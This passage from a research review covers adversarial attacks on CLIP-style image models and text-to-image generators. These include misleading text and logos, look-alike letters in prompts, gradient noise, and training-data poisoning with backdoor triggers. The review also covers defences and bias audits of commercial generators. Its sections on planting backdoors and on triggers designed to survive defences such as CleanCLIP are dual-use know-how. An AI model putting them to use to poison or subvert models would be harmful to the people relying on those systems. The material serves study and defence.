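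Both versions of LLaVA in the table use that CLIP model as their image encoder, but the one with the larger language model resisted the notes much better. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model can compensate for a vulnerable encoder. Size is not the only factor, however, since the 90-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the larger LLaVA. In a preliminary experiment, the team replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had scored better on the notes and saw no clear gain.

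Training data made a large difference among the CLIP-type models. With the writing visible, one architecture scored 89% when trained on a large unfiltered web collection, but 71% when trained on the subset that passed a CLIP similarity filter. This fits the evidence that the filter favours captions that repeat visible words. However, a model that is poor at recognising text is also hard to mislead with writing, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean better visual recognition.

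More recent work shows that the weakness persists in openly available models. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five sizes of CLIP trained on LAION-2B on four collections of pictures with misleading text. The models answered with the written label for 31% to 53% of the pictures, and the largest was not consistently better than the smallest. The paper also tested newer assistants on multiple-choice questions about such pictures. Qwen3-VL answered 63% to 70% correctly depending on its size, InternVL3.5 53% to 58%, and Gemma 3 44% to 48%. Hard questions could account for part of these low scores, so they are more useful for comparing models than for measuring how much the misleading words lowered accuracy. Larger models were not always more accurate here either, as the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5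 scored lower than the 8-billion one.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, so the leading commercial models may well have improved since then. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) reports that vision-language models read only one of two legible layers of text, but this concerns how well they read, not whether a word can override an object.

### Text and logos that don't name the target

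A defender can guard against the "iPod" note by looking for text that names one of the possible answers. Qraitem and colleagues therefore searched for things that mislead a model without naming any of those answers. They call these things artifacts and sort them into plain text, graphics containing text, and graphics without text.

The artifacts came from CC12M. CLIP ranked the dataset's images by how well they matched descriptions such as "a photo of a graphic", and the top 1% were kept. In a sample of 1,000 of these, fewer than 2% were not artifacts. Text-reading software then sorted the images, and those with text that exactly matched an answer were discarded, which left 87,000 artifacts. Some near-matches remained, including a logo reading "Japan Cloud" that shifted answers towards "Japan".

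The team then measured how strongly each artifact pulls pictures towards a target answer:

impact = share of pictures from other classes that the model assigns to the target after someone pastes in the artifact

They needed only ten pictures per class for this. They pasted the artifacts in random places, kept the most effective ones, and then looked for the best position, which was usually the top centre.

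The final tests used new pictures and covered five tasks: predicting a person's gender, their age group, whether they are smiling, the type of an aircraft, and the country where a photograph was taken. In the age task, the word "Retirement", a logo advertising pensions, or medical symbols could shift the prediction for a photograph of a younger person towards "senior".

A pasted logo might also change the answer just by hiding something important, such as part of the face. To rule this out, Qraitem and colleagues covered the same spot with a blank patch and discarded any picture that the model then got wrong:

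attack success rate = pictures assigned to the target with the artifact / pictures classified correctly with the blank patch

Suppose a model recognises 90 of 100 younger people when a patch covers the top of the picture, and labels 72 of those 90 "senior" when a pension logo replaces the patch. The success rate is 72 / 90, or 80%, which excludes the ten people the model didn't recognise with the patch.

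Single artifacts succeeded up to 90% of the time. Plain text worked best, and graphics without text worked worst. Combining text with a graphic raised success to nearly 100% in some cases. Artifacts found with one model were also up to 90% effective against others, which suggests that the models had learned similar associations from similar web data. They transferred least well to SigLIP, a relative of CLIP with a different training objective, but still often worked.

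These rates come from the best of 87,000 candidates, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary logo in a photograph misleads a model, but they show what a deliberate search can find.

The attacks worked better on the tasks about people than on those about aircraft or countries. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that text often accompanies pictures of people on the web, which would strengthen the association between the two. A simpler explanation is that the gender and smiling tasks have only two possible answers each, so a small change in the model's scores is enough to switch its answer. Comparing tasks with equal numbers of answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

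### Stricter curation and more informative prompts

In two comparisons, training on more carefully filtered data did little to weaken these associations. Qraitem and colleagues found that a model trained on DataComp, a web collection filtered more carefully than LAION, was only slightly more resistant than one trained on LAION. In the test with handwritten notes, a model trained on DataComp's largest set scored 68%, about the same as one trained on LAION-2B. DataComp's filters select images that match their captions well and resemble the pictures in standard tests. A company's logo captioned with the company's name matches very well, so this kind of filtering is unlikely to remove it.

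Describing the artifact in the prompt helped more. If someone has written "cat" on a picture of a dog, a user can compare the picture with the captions "a photo of a dog with 'cat' written on it" and "a photo of a cat with 'cat' written on it". Both captions mention the visible word, so the word no longer favours one of them as strongly. For graphics, Qraitem and colleagues had a captioning model write a description, such as "a yellow sign with a black hazard symbol", and added it to the prompt. They asked LLaVA to describe any text or graphics itself.

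This method cut attack success rates by up to 15% relative to ordinary prompts. An attack that had worked 80% of the time would still work 68% of the time, or 65% if the figure means percentage points. The method helped least with graphics that contain no text, perhaps because a description of a shape doesn't include what the model associates with it. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes giving the instruction to the image encoder instead. An encoder designed to accept instructions resisted misleading labels better when instructed to ignore text.

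### Look-alike letters in prompts

The input to a text-to-image model is the prompt, which can be altered by swapping characters that look alike. Many letters closely resemble letters in other scripts. The Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A, for example, look identical on screen, but a computer stores them as three different characters. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when one of these look-alikes, or homoglyphs, replaces an ordinary letter.

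Researchers changed letters in words that hardly matter to the picture. In "A photo of an actress", replacing the "o" in "of" with a similar character from Korean, Arabic or Oriya, an Indian script, made DALL-E 2 draw faces, clothes and jewellery stereotypical of the corresponding culture. In "A city in bright sunshine", replacing the "A" with its Greek lookalike produced cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which looked like Athens. Stable Diffusion 1.5 responded similarly, though sometimes less clearly.

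To measure the effect in Stable Diffusion, the team compared each picture with a description that names the culture, such as "a small Greek town". A separate CLIP model scored the similarity:

relative bias = average of [(similarity with the character − similarity without it) / similarity without it]

If the similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the relative bias is 25%. The Greek character mainly affected buildings, the Korean one strongly affected people, and the Arabic one affected people, buildings and other subjects such as food and clothing. The Cyrillic character had a weaker effect.

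The test prompts for this measurement contained the foreign letter as an extra symbol where an adjective would go, as in "a small o town" with a Greek "o". A reader would notice the extra symbol, so the measurement doesn't quite match the hidden attack. The examples with swapped letters show that the hidden version can work, but the scores don't measure how often it does.

Struppek and colleagues give good evidence that the effect comes from the text encoder. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 both use CLIP's text encoder, which places the letters of each script in their own region of its vector space. The team subtracted the vector of a Latin letter from that of a Korean one and added the difference to the vector of an ordinary English prompt. The pictures took on Korean features, although the text of the prompt had not changed.

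An association test, which measured whether a script's letters lie closer than Latin letters to words about the matching culture, gave the same result. The difference was significant for all five scripts tested, with effect sizes from 1.07 to 1.86 standard deviations. In a version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages, it was not significant for any of them. CLIP's training captions were mostly English, so a Greek letter in a caption probably tended to accompany a picture of something Greek. A model trained on plenty of ordinary Greek text would be less likely to associate the letter with temples and islands. However, the experiment tested only the multilingual encoder's vectors, not pictures made with it.

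Finally, they retrained CLIP's text encoder for 500 steps so that it gives a prompt the same vector whether the prompt contains a Latin "o" or a look-alike from another script. This removed nearly all of the effect for the five characters they tested, and a standard measure of image quality barely changed. Converting look-alikes to Latin letters before the prompt reaches the model would be simpler, but it could garble the names of people and places that users deliberately write in their own script.

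Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could insert the characters into a user's prompt unnoticed, through a tool for improving prompts or a website that offers ready-made ones. The effect weakened in longer prompts and when the prompt specified features such as hair colour. Both generators date from 2022, and newer ones that use other text encoders may react differently. Users can also benefit from the effect, since adding a letter from their own script could move a generator away from its Western defaults.

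### Noise computed from the model

All these attacks depend on what the model learned to associate. Pixel noise works differently. To make a model call an apple a car, the attacker calculates the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel value on the score for "car". Then they shift every value slightly in the direction that raises the score. If no value may change by more than ε, the score rises by roughly

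ε × Σ |gᵢ|

where gᵢ is the effect of pixel value i and the sum runs over all of them. For CLIP's roughly 150,000 values, with ε at 4/255 and an average effect of just 0.0001, the similarity would rise by about 0.24. In the example with the surgeon and the nurse, a gap of 0.10 was enough to decide the answer. Real models don't respond this evenly, so attackers recalculate the gradient after each small step, but the sum shows how changes too faint to see can add up.

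This calculation does not require apples and cars to have appeared together in the data. The attacker can usually choose any target, including one unrelated to the picture. *Pixels still beat text* compares pixel changes with written labels on CLIP. It reports that, with small pictures from a standard collection, turning one class into another by following the gradient was generally very easy, and concludes that pixel changes remain the more powerful method.

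Logo attacks and gradient-based noise attacks call for different remedies. Better captions and more balanced data should weaken the link between pension logos and old age, but there's no reason to expect them to stop an attacker who can compute gradients. Computing gradients requires the model's parameters or a good substitute, whereas an attacker can find an effective logo using only queries. People can see the logo but may not notice the noise.

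Noise can still harm groups unequally, as the weaker alterations did in image search, so an unequal result doesn't mean the attack worked by exploiting a stereotype.

### Which attacks exploit social bias

An attack exploits social bias if it works through something the model associates with a group of people. The handwritten notes exploit a model's reliance on text, which is a spurious correlation when the text is unrelated to the object. They don't exploit social bias, because a note reading "taxi" on a clock involves no group. An attacker could use the same reliance to get an insulting label applied to a photograph of a person, but the insult would come from the attacker.

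The tests by Qraitem and colleagues exploit both social stereotypes and other spurious correlations. Among the text that pushed predictions towards "senior" was "senors", which must work mainly through its spelling. "VODKA" pushed predictions towards "woman", which fits no obvious stereotype. Graphics without text are better evidence of social associations, because spelling cannot explain their effect. Moustaches pushed predictions towards "man" and heart-shaped logos towards "woman". But graphics without text were also the least effective artifacts, and the highest success rates came from combinations that included text. The success rate of nearly 100% therefore shows how far an attacker can exploit spurious correlations in general, not social bias specifically.

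Even the graphics show only an association, not harm to a particular group. The study does not report, for example, whether a pension logo leads the model to label women "senior" more often than men.

Look-alike letters are the clearest case of this kind of attack. A single such character in a prompt makes an image generator draw on what it has learned about a culture, and the resulting pictures of people show ethnic stereotypes. The team traced the cause to a specific part of the system. An attacker can choose which culture the images reflect. Some results are harmless, such as Greek buildings, but the same method could add one ethnic group to every picture of an unflattering subject.

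Adding Arabic script to the background of a photograph might make CLIP more likely to associate the person in it with terrorism. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a unit in CLIP that responds to images of the words "terrorism" and "attack", and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". When the researchers compared images of written words, "Muslims" was closer to "terrorist" than any other word that doesn't contain "terror", with a similarity of 0.52. CLIP also recognised Arabic writing as a sign of a region, although it apparently couldn't understand the words. An experiment could test the effect of the script by comparing versions of the same photographs with Arabic writing, Latin writing, no writing, and a blank patch, which would show whether covering part of the image changes the result.

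## How well defences and debiasing hold up in tests

A defender can filter the data before training, change how the model learns from it, or repair the finished model. Researchers have mostly tested these defences against false labels and planted triggers. They have rarely checked how the defences affect ordinary social bias, or whether methods for reducing that bias also stop an attacker.

### What filters catch

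A similarity filter removes crude poison, such as an aeroplane captioned as a sheep, if its threshold is set correctly. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) points out that the right threshold differs between attacks and is hard to work out in advance. The filter also needs a model free of poison.

Clean-label poison, such as the banana pictures with a patch, evades detection because its captions are true. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues tested a different detector, Anti-Backdoor Learning, which tries to isolate poisoned examples during training. It found 65% of 1,500 falsely captioned pairs with a visible patch and 54% of 1,500 with a faint overlay, but only three of 1,500 poisoned pairs with true captions. True captions also help hide the social skews that Naseh and colleagues planted.

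Deduplication can weaken targeted attacks, which repeat one picture, but should do little against backdoor attacks, which put a trigger on many different pictures. SemDeDup, a widely used deduplication method, turns each image into a vector and keeps only one image from each set of near-copies.

### How filters change who is in the data

*Who's in and who's out?*, an audit by Rachel Hong and colleagues, examined how filtering a dataset with CLIP changes which people are represented in it. They applied the filter to 12.8 million image-text pairs from the web and kept the best-matching 30%, as the makers of the DataComp dataset had done. They used Amazon's face-analysis software to label about 11,000 single-face pictures from the unfiltered pool.

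Before filtering, there were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women, and afterwards there were 63.9% more. Men's share rose only from about 59% to 62%. The filter kept roughly 29% of the pictures of men and 25% of those of women. Among people under 20, however, it kept a larger share of the pictures of girls and young women than of boys and young men.

The filter also removed captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" much more often than captions with other identity terms. It kept 48% of English captions, more than for any other language, so the English share of the captions must have risen from 35.5% to about 57%.

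Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, meaning that the filter removes more from groups that were already scarce. Their results for race don't fit that pattern well. Pictures labelled Asian passed the filter least often, but those labelled White had the second-lowest pass rate, below Latino and Black, even though White people were in the majority.

Filtering can change associations as well as numbers. Captions with "career" or "technology" passed the filter more often when they mentioned men, and those with "queen" or "valentines" when they mentioned women. A developer who filters out mismatched pairs for security could therefore strengthen a stereotype. But the audit can't separate CLIP's own bias from differences in how well websites caption their pictures, and it didn't include training a model on the data. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language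 Models* (2025) reports lower representation-bias scores for CLIP-filtered data (11 to 27) than for an English-language baseline (28 to 36), so filtering doesn't always make a model more skewed.

In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested deduplication by training CLIP separately on LAION-400M and on two half-sized versions of it, one made with SemDeDup and the other with their own method. FairDeDup uses 110 descriptions that combine age, gender, skin tone and race. From each set of near-copies, it keeps the picture that best fits whichever description is least represented so far.

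Neither way of halving the data cost more than 0.8 percentage points on six standard tests. The effects on groups were larger. The table shows the gap between groups in how often each model recognised people's occupations, in percentage points:

| Gap measured | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, average occupation | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Gender, worst occupation | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
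| Skin tone, average occupation | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Skin tone, worst occupation | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |

SemDeDup slightly reduced the gaps between age groups, while FairDeDup widened one of them. It seems that only one model was trained per dataset, so differences of about a point could be due to chance. The increase in the worst gender gap is harder to attribute to chance, especially because gender skew in image search also rose with SemDeDup.

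*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns that a model filtering its own training data tends to select examples that confirm what it has already learned. It suggests filtering some subgroups more strictly than others. That could preserve diversity, but it would also make it easier for an attacker to insert mismatched image-text pairs into a subgroup with a looser threshold.

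### Breaking false links in CLIP

CleanCLIP repairs a poisoned model by training it further on clean pairs with two losses:

total loss = λ₁ × CLIP loss + λ₂ × self-supervised loss

The CLIP loss matches images with captions as usual. The self-supervised loss makes each image's vector similar to that of a distorted copy and different from those of other images, and does the same for captions. A poisoned model gives all images with the trigger similar vectors, close to that of the word "banana". The self-supervised loss separates these vectors again according to what else the images show.

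Bansal and colleagues poisoned 1,500 of three million image-text training pairs, then fine-tuned the model on 100,000 clean pairs using both the CLIP loss and a self-supervised loss. The success rate of all four attacks fell from between 84% and 99.9% to about 11% or less, and accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Both losses were necessary, because the CLIP loss alone left each attack at least 70% effective, and the self-supervised loss alone removed the backdoors but cut accuracy from about 19% to between 11% and 13%.

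CleanCLIP also reduced the attack's success on OpenAI's much stronger CLIP, which had been poisoned through fine-tuning, from 94.6% to 17%, while accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%. The results depend on the amount and source of the clean data. In the smaller model, the patch backdoor still worked 53% of the time after fine-tuning on 10,000 clean pairs, and 29% of the time after fine-tuning on 100,000 pairs from MSCOCO instead of the original dataset.

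*Neural Antidote* (2025) repairs CLIP without changing its encoders. It estimates what the trigger looks like and adjusts the text prompt for each class so that pictures with the trigger no longer match the attacker's label. Across seven attacks, the average attack success rate after the repair was 0.39%, with 58.86% accuracy on ordinary pictures.

A developer training from scratch has a harder problem because the poison is still in the data. CleanCLIP's combined loss failed against three of four attacks when Bansal and colleagues used it at this stage. SafeCLIP, the method in *Better Safe than Sorry*, therefore delays matching suspicious images with their captions:

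1. It trains on images and captions separately for about five passes through the data. A cat picture moves towards other cats and a plane caption towards other plane captions, so a false pairing of the two stays far apart.
2. It makes one pass with the CLIP loss at a very low learning rate, which is enough to bring genuine pairs closer together.
3. It splits the pairs by similarity into a safe set and a risky set. Only the safe set gets the CLIP loss, while training on the risky set continues with images and captions kept separate.
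4. It gradually enlarges the safe set as training continues.

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman report that their defence, SafeCLIP, reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0%, and that of backdoor attacks from as much as 100% to 0%, without reducing CLIP's performance.

*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, from September 2025, replaces captions instead of setting pairs aside. The method divides each image into patches and each caption into words or parts of words, then looks for the cheapest way to assign one to the other:

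matching cost = minimum over T of Σ T(u, v) × (1 − similarity of patch u and word v)

T(u, v) is the amount of patch u assigned to word v, and every patch and word must be fully assigned. An added term speeds up the calculation. Each image then gets the best-matching caption from a pool of 10,000, so a poisoned picture of a cat should lose its plane caption and get one about a cat. Comparing patches with words can reveal a mismatch that a single vector for the whole picture would hide.

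The study compared this method with SafeCLIP and with RoCLIP, an earlier defence that also replaces captions but compares whole images with whole captions. All the models trained on one million pairs. The attack columns show success rates, and the last column shows average accuracy on ten ordinary tests:

| Defence | Targeted | Patch | Patch, true captions | Faint overlay | Warped image | Accuracy |
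|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 93.3% | 71.0% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 10.4% |
| RoCLIP | 56.3% | 11.7% | 5.3% | 23.7% | 26.3% | 9.3% |
| SafeCLIP | 6.3% | 0% | 0% | 5.5% | 3.4% | 11.7% |
| Optimal transport | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.1% |

The difference between the last two defences is less certain than it looks, because every targeted result is a multiple of 6.25%, which suggests that the team attacked only 16 pictures and that each one accounts for 6.25%. The paper also gives two poisoning rates for these attacks, 0.05% and 0.5%. It criticises SafeCLIP for setting aside too much clean data, more than 70% in one case, but SafeCLIP's models were still more accurate than the undefended model. The main drawback of optimal transport is the extra computation, which the team says could limit its use on large datasets.

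True captions made the patch harder to detect but no harder to neutralise. In a clean-label attack on "banana", the image already shows a banana that matches the caption, so the model probably relies less on the patch and learns a weaker link to it.

*Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas) uses a language model to list visible features that might go with each caption, such as paws or sharp teeth for a dog. During training, the image encoder learns to match image patches with these features and to give little weight to patches that match none of them. A trigger pasted onto many pictures doesn't consistently coincide with any feature, so it should get little weight. The method also reduces the influence of image-caption pairs that match poorly overall.

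On MSCOCO, a caption about the attacker's target ranked first for 90.7% of pictures with a patch when no defence was used, 5.4% with CleanCLIP and 0.9% with Ishmam and Thomas's defence. With their defence, retrieval scores on ordinary pictures were mostly within about a point of an unpoisoned model's on MSCOCO, but up to six points lower on Flickr30k, a smaller dataset. Some of the paper's figures for competing defences can't be right, because they show fewer hits in the first five results than in the first one. Ishmam and Thomas expect their defence to work less well on charts and abstract text, which have few features to match.

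These results are good, but they come from small datasets. The models in the optimal-transport comparison averaged only 9% to 13% accuracy, and a method that works on a million pairs may be too slow or behave differently on 400 million.

### Finding a planted skew in an image generator

A planted skew in a text-to-image model is harder to test for because there is no single wrong answer. One detector, OpenBias, uses a language model to propose biases from captions, then checks generated pictures for them. According to *AutoDebias*, Naseh and colleagues found that OpenBias had trouble reliably detecting the skews they had planted.

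AutoDebias, which Cai, Rahman and colleagues published at the CVPR conference in 2026, starts from the pictures. It generates a few from a prompt and asks a vision-language model to name anything that appears consistently without having been requested. The model might report that every doctor wears a bandana and suggest a surgical cap as an alternative. AutoDebias then calculates

severity = share of pictures with the feature − expected share

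and keeps features that exceed a threshold. To remove them, it fine-tunes the generator for 500 steps. A version of CLIP scores the generated pictures, and the training favours those that resemble the alternatives. In between, ordinary training on LAION pictures preserves image quality.

This only partly solves the problem of finding a bias nobody has named. The defender can work without a list of biases but still needs prompts that trigger the bias, and the prompts in the tests already contained the trigger words. Checking every pair from 1,000 common words would take about 500,000 prompts and, at ten pictures each, five million pictures. Testing single words would take far fewer and could work when a skew spreads to prompts containing only one of the trigger words, as it did in Naseh and colleagues' example of female professors.

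Using ten pictures per check, AutoDebias identified planted biases with an average accuracy of 91.6% across five categories. OpenBias averaged 31.1% on the two categories it could handle. However, people had first removed ambiguous pictures, and AutoDebias instructed its vision-language model that the pictures must contain biases. The test therefore shows that AutoDebias can usually identify a bias known to be there, but is weak evidence that AutoDebias can tell a poisoned generator from a clean one.

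For removal, the team planted 17 biases in Stable Diffusion 2.0 using Naseh and colleagues' method. Three vision-language models judged how often the planted feature still appeared. The comparison included two tools made for ordinary bias, UCE and InterpretDiffusion:

| Judge | Poisoned model | UCE | InterpretDiffusion | AutoDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 88.4% | 58.9% | 63.1% | 11.8% |
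| Llama 3.2 | 86.4% | 31.5% | 36.1% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | 39.9% | 42.0% | 20.4% |

AutoDebias did best according to every judge, and measured image quality was largely preserved. Cowboy hats, for example, still appeared in 40% to 49% of pictures, so the abstract's description of the remaining bias as "negligible" is too generous. The judges also sometimes disagreed widely. After UCE, Qwen detected the planted racial feature in 95% of pictures and Gemini in 1.7%. The ranking of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than the individual rates.

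Cai and colleagues tested AutoDebias only on planted biases, so its effect on ordinary social bias is unknown. They define bias as the difference between a feature's share and a desired share, but they train the model to make the feature as rare as possible and count a lower rate as better. That makes sense for a top hat that nobody requested, but making a social group as rare as possible can replace one skew with another.

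A score of zero, meaning that judges find the planted feature in no pictures, would clearly be the wrong goal for a repair. The *AutoDebias* supplement lists the planted gender bias as female nurses, which is also a common stereotype. After the repair, the judges found this feature in only 8% to 10% of pictures, which would mean that about nine in ten nurses were no longer women. Similarly, Qwen found dark-skinned doctors in 6.7% of pictures after the repair, whereas Naseh and colleagues had found them in 18.2% of pictures from the same generator before any attack. This second comparison is rough because the prompts and judges differed.

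### Why success at one aim need not bring the other

Poisoning defences are designed to remove links that an attacker created, whereas debiasing aims for a chosen balance between groups. SafeCLIP will put a picture of a male surgeon captioned "a surgeon at work" in its safe set, along with thousands of similar pairs, because the caption matches the image. CleanCLIP fine-tunes on data that has no triggers but is still socially skewed, so it can teach the model the usual associations again.

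Replacing captions could even make bias worse. In the three-pair example of contrastive training, the photo of the surgeon matched "a nurse at a bedside" better than its own caption. A defence that gives each picture its best-matching caption would then label the surgeon as a nurse. It is unclear whether this happens often enough to matter, because the optimal-transport study compared attack success and overall accuracy, not accuracy for different groups.

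Debiasing can miss a backdoor that is rarely triggered, because it barely changes the overall share of each group. Suppose an image generator draws women in half its pictures of engineers, but draws only men when the prompt contains a trigger. If 1% of prompts for engineers contain the trigger, women still make up 49.5% of the engineers. An audit of group shares would detect almost no bias, so a method that balances those shares would change very little.

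The few tests that combine the two aims support this distinction. UCE and InterpretDiffusion, which were designed to balance ordinary biases, left much of the planted bias in place. The debiased versions of CLIP that Lazzaro and colleagues attacked were no safer than the original. Apparently nobody has done the reverse and applied a defence such as SafeCLIP to a poisoned dataset, then measured gaps between groups as well as attack success. Slyman and colleagues' results on deduplication suggest that these gaps could change even when overall accuracy doesn't.

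### Attackers who know the defence

CleanCLIP has undergone the most demanding tests. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, noticed that the distorted image copies used in CleanCLIP's training resemble the noisy triggers from earlier experiments, so training on them teaches the model to ignore those triggers. They designed triggers that survive the distortions, such as a patch of coloured stripes or the word "Watermarked" printed across the picture. After CleanCLIP, the stripes still worked 62.3% of the time and the watermark 42.4%. After RoCLIP, the rates were 82.0% and 59.1%.

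Giving the self-supervised loss more weight did not remove the stripes backdoor. Adding stripes to the distortions helped against another striped trigger but not against the watermark. A defender also can't anticipate every pattern. Singh and colleagues note that an earlier attack, BadCLIP, had bypassed CleanCLIP, though it needed access to the model. The low attack success rates reported for CleanCLIP therefore apply to the triggers in its original tests, not to backdoors in general.

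Their own defence, PAR, makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like. It fine-tunes on clean pairs while pushing the model's vectors away from where the poisoned model put them:

loss = CLIP loss − distance from the poisoned model's vectors

Once the distance term passes a set limit, it no longer affects training, and the model recovers its accuracy using only the CLIP loss. PAR reduced the watermark attack's success rate from 95.6% to 18.1%, while accuracy fell from 56.9% to 53.4%, about the same as with CleanCLIP. It also worked with generated image-caption pairs in place of real ones. But Singh and colleagues designed these triggers to defeat CleanCLIP and RoCLIP, so they are an easier test for PAR.

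SafeCLIP and optimal transport both assume an attacker who knows the model and the training algorithm, but they are tested against standard attacks that don't use that knowledge to get around the defence. An informed attacker might try to get poisoned pairs into SafeCLIP's safe set by choosing pictures that partly fit the false caption. Semantic Shield assumes an attacker who doesn't know the model at all, and Ishmam and Thomas acknowledge that someone could attack the defence's language model through the captions.

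An attacker could evade AutoDebias by planting a weaker skew. The main paper gives the severity threshold as 0.6 and the supplement gives it as 0.3, but only 0.3 matches the reported results. At that threshold, a feature has to appear 30 percentage points more often than expected before AutoDebias corrects it. Naseh and colleagues' attack on pictures of Chinese people eating raised the share of old people by only 24.9 points, so AutoDebias would not correct that skew if the defender used the clean model's rate as the expected rate. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch it, but the supplement reports more false alarms and worse-looking pictures at that level.

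Tests of defences against altered inputs also leave out attackers who adapt to the defence. Lazzaro and colleagues did not test JPEG compression against an attacker who plans for it. A prompt that describes a pasted logo helps least when the logo contains no text, so an attacker could choose a logo without text. Knowing that a developer checks content hashes, however, doesn't help an attacker produce a different image with the same hash.

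## What has been observed in deployed systems and in the people who use them

Laboratory experiments show what attackers and defenders can do, but not what deployed systems produce for their users. Although companies seldom let outsiders inspect the training data, anyone can prompt these systems and count who appears in the images they generate.

### Opposite defaults in two commercial generators

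Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, did this with two image generators as they stood in late January 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. He gave each of them four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable, adding only the word "photorealistic", and generated 400 pictures per prompt. Software then labelled the perceived gender, race and age of the main person in each picture:

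| Prompt | Women, GPT | Women, Gemini | Mean age, GPT | Mean age, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% | 33.7 | 24.1 |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% | 32.9 | 25.3 |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% | 31.2 | 28.1 |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% | 29.0 | 28.5 |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% | 31.7 | 26.5 |

Women make up 61.5% of all 3,200 pictures, a mild skew that describes neither system on its own. The GPT column also shows that an audit with too few prompts can mislead, because the model hardly ever draws women for "a human being" but favours them for "someone".

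Gemini drew women 94% of the time, which is hard to explain as a bias copied from Google's private training data if that data resembles LAION-400M, where men outnumber women. Later training on users' preferences could have produced this default, or Google's data could be unusual. Balestrio treats both systems as black boxes and doesn't try to identify the cause.

The software labelled about 96% of the people in each system's pictures as White. It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures, and 38 Black people and six Asian people in GPT's. These labels are less certain than the gender labels. For the prompt "a person", Gemini's average skin tone was about 5 on the ten-step Monk scale, where 10 is darkest, yet nearly everyone it drew was labelled White. Balestrio suggests that blush and warm make-up on the women darkened the measured tone. The software may instead be too quick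 to label people with medium skin as White.

The ages don't follow a simple stereotype either. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) analysed 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women are portrayed as younger than men, especially in high-status jobs. GPT's pictures fit this pattern, since the prompts that produced more women also produced younger people. In Gemini's pictures, the prompts that produced more women produced older people.

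### Occupations, then and now

Most earlier audits asked for pictures of people in particular jobs. According to Balestrio's summary, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found that prompts naming no gender or race produced pictures that exaggerated existing disparities, and that explicitly asking for the opposite of the stereotype helped only a little. Luccioni and colleagues studied the same problem in diffusion models in *Stable Bias* (2023). *The Digital Mirror* (2025) describes an audit of over 15,000 pictures from DALL-E 2, in which women in female-dominated jobs smiled and tilted their heads down more often than men did. An audit that only counted how many men and women appeared would have missed this. Whether such results amount to amplification depends on which training pictures they are compared with, and the training pictures for commercial systems are private.

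*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-image-1 with four versions of Stable Diffusion on five occupations. The Stable Diffusion models drew men in 84.5% of their pictures and GPT-image-1 in 68.5%. This suggests some improvement, but GPT-image-1 drew only 20 pictures per occupation, all from one prompt, so its figure for a single occupation has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Its overall figure is also doubtful, because a share of 100 pictures must be a whole-number percentage. Either the count excludes some pictures or the 68.5% is wrong.

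Men appeared in 35% of GPT-image-1's pictures of nurses, compared with 40–42% for the three newer versions of Stable Diffusion. The study describes the lower figure as better. That makes sense if the target is the real workforce, where most nurses are women, but not if it is an even split.

These audits all concern generators. Ramos and colleagues tested assistants for social bias, but they had built those assistants themselves, so we can't tell from their results what users of commercial image-reading assistants get.

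### Who looks attractive

A system can draw equal numbers of every group and still portray some more favourably. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) generated 51,300 faces with 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026. The prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels with two genders and eight jobs, and none mentioned looks. Three automated measures, each trained on judgements from different people, scored the faces for attractiveness.

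On the two main measures, 24 of the 27 systems produced faces that scored higher than photographs of real people. White faces also scored higher than Black and Nigerian faces in every system. The highest-ranked group varied by measure, but Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces ranked in the bottom three places on all three measures.

The measures might favour White faces, so the team also applied them to photographs. On the first measure, White people scored 0.23 standard deviations above Black people in photographs and 0.61 above them in generated pictures. The gap grew from 0.38 to 0.74 on the second measure and from 0.03 to 0.17 on the third. A constant bias towards White faces would have produced equal gaps in both sets. The check can't rule out a bias that gets stronger on smooth, polished pictures. It also doesn't show amplification in the strict sense, because the photographs came from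 research collections, not from the generators' training data.

The team also had 550 US adults rate 1,374 of the faces from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with enough rated pictures scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

Over three versions of Midjourney, the gap between generated and real faces shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations in the automated scores but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points in the human ratings. A company that relied on the automated scores would conclude that it was fixing the problem. Alvero and colleagues suggest that software trained on real photographs may miss what makes newer synthetic faces appealing, though they didn't test this.

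### When a correction overshoots

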